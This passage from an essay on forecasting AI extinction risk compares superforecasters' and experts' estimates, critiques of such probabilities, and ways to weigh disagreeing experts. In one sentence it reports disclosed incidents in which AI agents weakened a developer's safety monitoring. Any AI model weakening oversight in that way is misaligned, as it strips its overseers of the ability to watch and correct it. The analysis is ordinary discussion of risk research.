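The products differ by a factor of 12.6, because the first part differs by a factor of 4.2 and the second by a factor of 3. They are rough, because the figures are medians and the second column covers extinction from any cause. They are also well below the groups' overall estimates of extinction from AI, partly because AI could become dangerous after 2070 or without such rapid growth.

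Now suppose that AI progress persuades everyone that there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' product would rise to 0.6% and the experts' to 1.8%. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk would be 16 times as high as before, even though they hadn't changed their minds about how dangerous such AI would be. The remaining factor of 3 between the groups would come entirely from their disagreement about that danger, and a forecast of a test score can't show who is right about it.

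In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same dates for artificial general intelligence. The sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration also gave similar chances of powerful AI by 2100 (90% and 88%), but their final risk estimates were 0.12% and 20%. If those risks depended entirely on such AI, the chance of disaster once it arrives would be 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned participants.

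The split depends on how "powerful" AI is defined, however. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that the two groups may have pictured different things when they agreed about "powerful" AI. If the sceptics imagined a good office assistant and the concerned group imagined something that could outwit governments, they still disagree partly about capabilities, and progress over the next few years could test that part of the disagreement.

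The tournament's next answers will mostly concern the first part again. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

Evidence about the second part has to come from how capable AI behaves and whether people can correct it. OpenAI disclosed some in October and November 2026, including incidents in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. These incidents count against the view that capable AI will simply do what its developers want, although the company did find the behaviour. Suppose someone who considers advanced AI very dangerous would have given such incidents a 90% chance of happening by now, and someone who considers it fairly safe would have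 given them 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 to 1, which is small compared with a 170-fold disagreement.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 20% by 2100 might have put it at only 1% by the end of 2026, so the absence favours a sceptic by about 1.01 to 1.

### Whether the probabilities are worth using

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not inform policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can combine physics with the record of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one, but no comparable theory covers AI and the people who govern it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good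 record can't show that someone's judgment about very rare events is reliable.

They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that, and so exaggerates every rare danger. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

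Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the log score. If a referee asked only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough, because five or six of the events would happen, while the second forecaster's probabilities would add up to eleven. Cruder exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, probably none will happen, and that result will favor an accurate forecaster by 20 to 1.

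A track record can therefore show that a forecaster habitually overstates rare dangers, but only over hundreds of suitable questions, many more than the tournament has resolved. Even then, it would be unclear whether someone who judges the risk of rare storms and coups well can also judge the risk of extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on that point.

They add that the superforecasters' numbers deserve attention if anyone's do, because earlier research found that superforecasters did better than experts in a field. The later accuracy study weakens this advice, since the experts matched the superforecasters overall and did better on AI.

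Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and think skill at predicting some milestones can carry over to others. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, goes further and proposes using people's forecasting records to judge their views of AI in general. Hickman argues that we should be slower to believe people who call AI hype if the pace of progress keeps surprising them. This is fair for claims about AI's future capabilities, but much less so for claims about how it will affect people.

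Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, also argues that forecasters can predict unusual events. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a forecast made with little precedent, but forecasters could see troops gathering at the border, and those forecasting extinction have no equivalent evidence.

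Hickman also argues that numbers make disagreements clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely". In one of her examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack using AI, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. The error partly supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had used only words.

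Karger's more modest defence is that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large or small, and published estimates let them see where they differ. Karger concedes that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, and that policymakers find it hard to act on a number without an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay made the more damaging reply that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. Uncertainty this deep is a reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted over restricting it.

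### How an outsider can judge experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a novice can look at how well the experts argue, what other experts think, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

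Track records are useful because some claims become easier to check with time. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but can see whether one happens on the predicted day. The forecast of an Olympiad medal became easier to check in this way, but forecasts of extinction do not.

Goldman also says that an expert must know a substantial number of truths about a subject, not just slightly more than other people. The AI experts gave the four results an average probability of only 25%. That was better than the superforecasters' 10%, but it hardly shows substantial knowledge even of the near future. Extinction risk may have no experts in Goldman's sense.

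Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he regarded that outcome as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's track record gave no reason to defer to him more than to other people who had thought hard about the subject. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, but enormous amounts of computing power and data have driven progress since then.

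Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked, and later conceded that the post had not properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's early insight. A fair assessment would include every dated forecast, including the Olympiad medal forecast, on which Yudkowsky did better than Christiano. People who expected too little progress should be judged by the same test. In the persuasion tournament, one team noted the argument that Yudkowsky's views deserved little weight because his predictions had been wrong, and others discounted short timelines because enthusiasts had been wrong before. The enthusiasts had been wrong, but the tournament's forecasts of AI progress still turned out much too low.

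The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, since those with spotless records have often made no large claims. Ngo recommends correcting for a bold thinker's overconfidence, then taking the corrected view seriously. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky assigns some key claims a 90% probability and everyone else assigns them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's estimate to correct for overconfidence, then giving it 30% of the weight and the others' estimate 70%, produces 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, about twice the others' estimate.

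Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a case where the probability matters a great deal. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of them if the figure is below 50%. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but Garfinkel's and Shah's are good reasons not to adopt his probability estimate.

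### Choosing the weights

The table combines the tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, using different weights. The first row is for someone who thinks the superforecasters' longer record should count for much more.

| Basis for the weights | Weight on experts | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 for superforecasters | 9% | 0.6% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 1.7% |
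| AI results with one common cause (2.8 to 1) | 74% | 2.3% |
| AI results as if independent (65 to 1) | 98.5% | 3.0% |

Changing the weights from equal to 65 to 1 less than doubles the estimate, because the higher number already makes up most of an ordinary average with equal weights. The method of averaging matters about as much. With equal weights, the geometric mean (the square root of 3 × 0.38) is 1.1%. The last two rows also apply a record of AI results to the second part of the risk, which those results mostly didn't test.

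Equal weights are a sensible default when records are short, and combining forecasts clearly improved accuracy in the tournament. But an equally weighted average depends on who takes part, and inviting twenty more worried experts would raise it without adding any facts. Goldman argues that people who would agree with a leading expert whatever the truth add nothing to that expert's word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. Because 42% of the experts are linked to one movement, the 89 experts certainly amount to fewer than 89 independent opinions.

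Weighting people's opinions by their records can also harm a community's judgement. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads and can see one another's records. When the scientists also adopted the opinions of those with the best records, the community settled too early on the views of a few people, which made it less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts. A coin is much simpler than AI, but the same thing could happen if everyone began to defer to the handful of people who foresaw the Olympiad medal.

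The remaining option is to judge the arguments. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising for novices, who lack the experts' training. It is less hopeless here, because many of the arguments in the tournament were not technical and evidence has since emerged on some of them. Several teams had argued that current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough to go much further, and progress since then has weakened that argument considerably. Others had argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, since an AI would have to reach remote islands and isolated tribes. No benchmark has tested that argument. It also concerns only extinction in the strict sense, so it gives little reason to doubt that an AI could kill nine people in ten.

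Some decisions don't require choosing which group to trust. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share.
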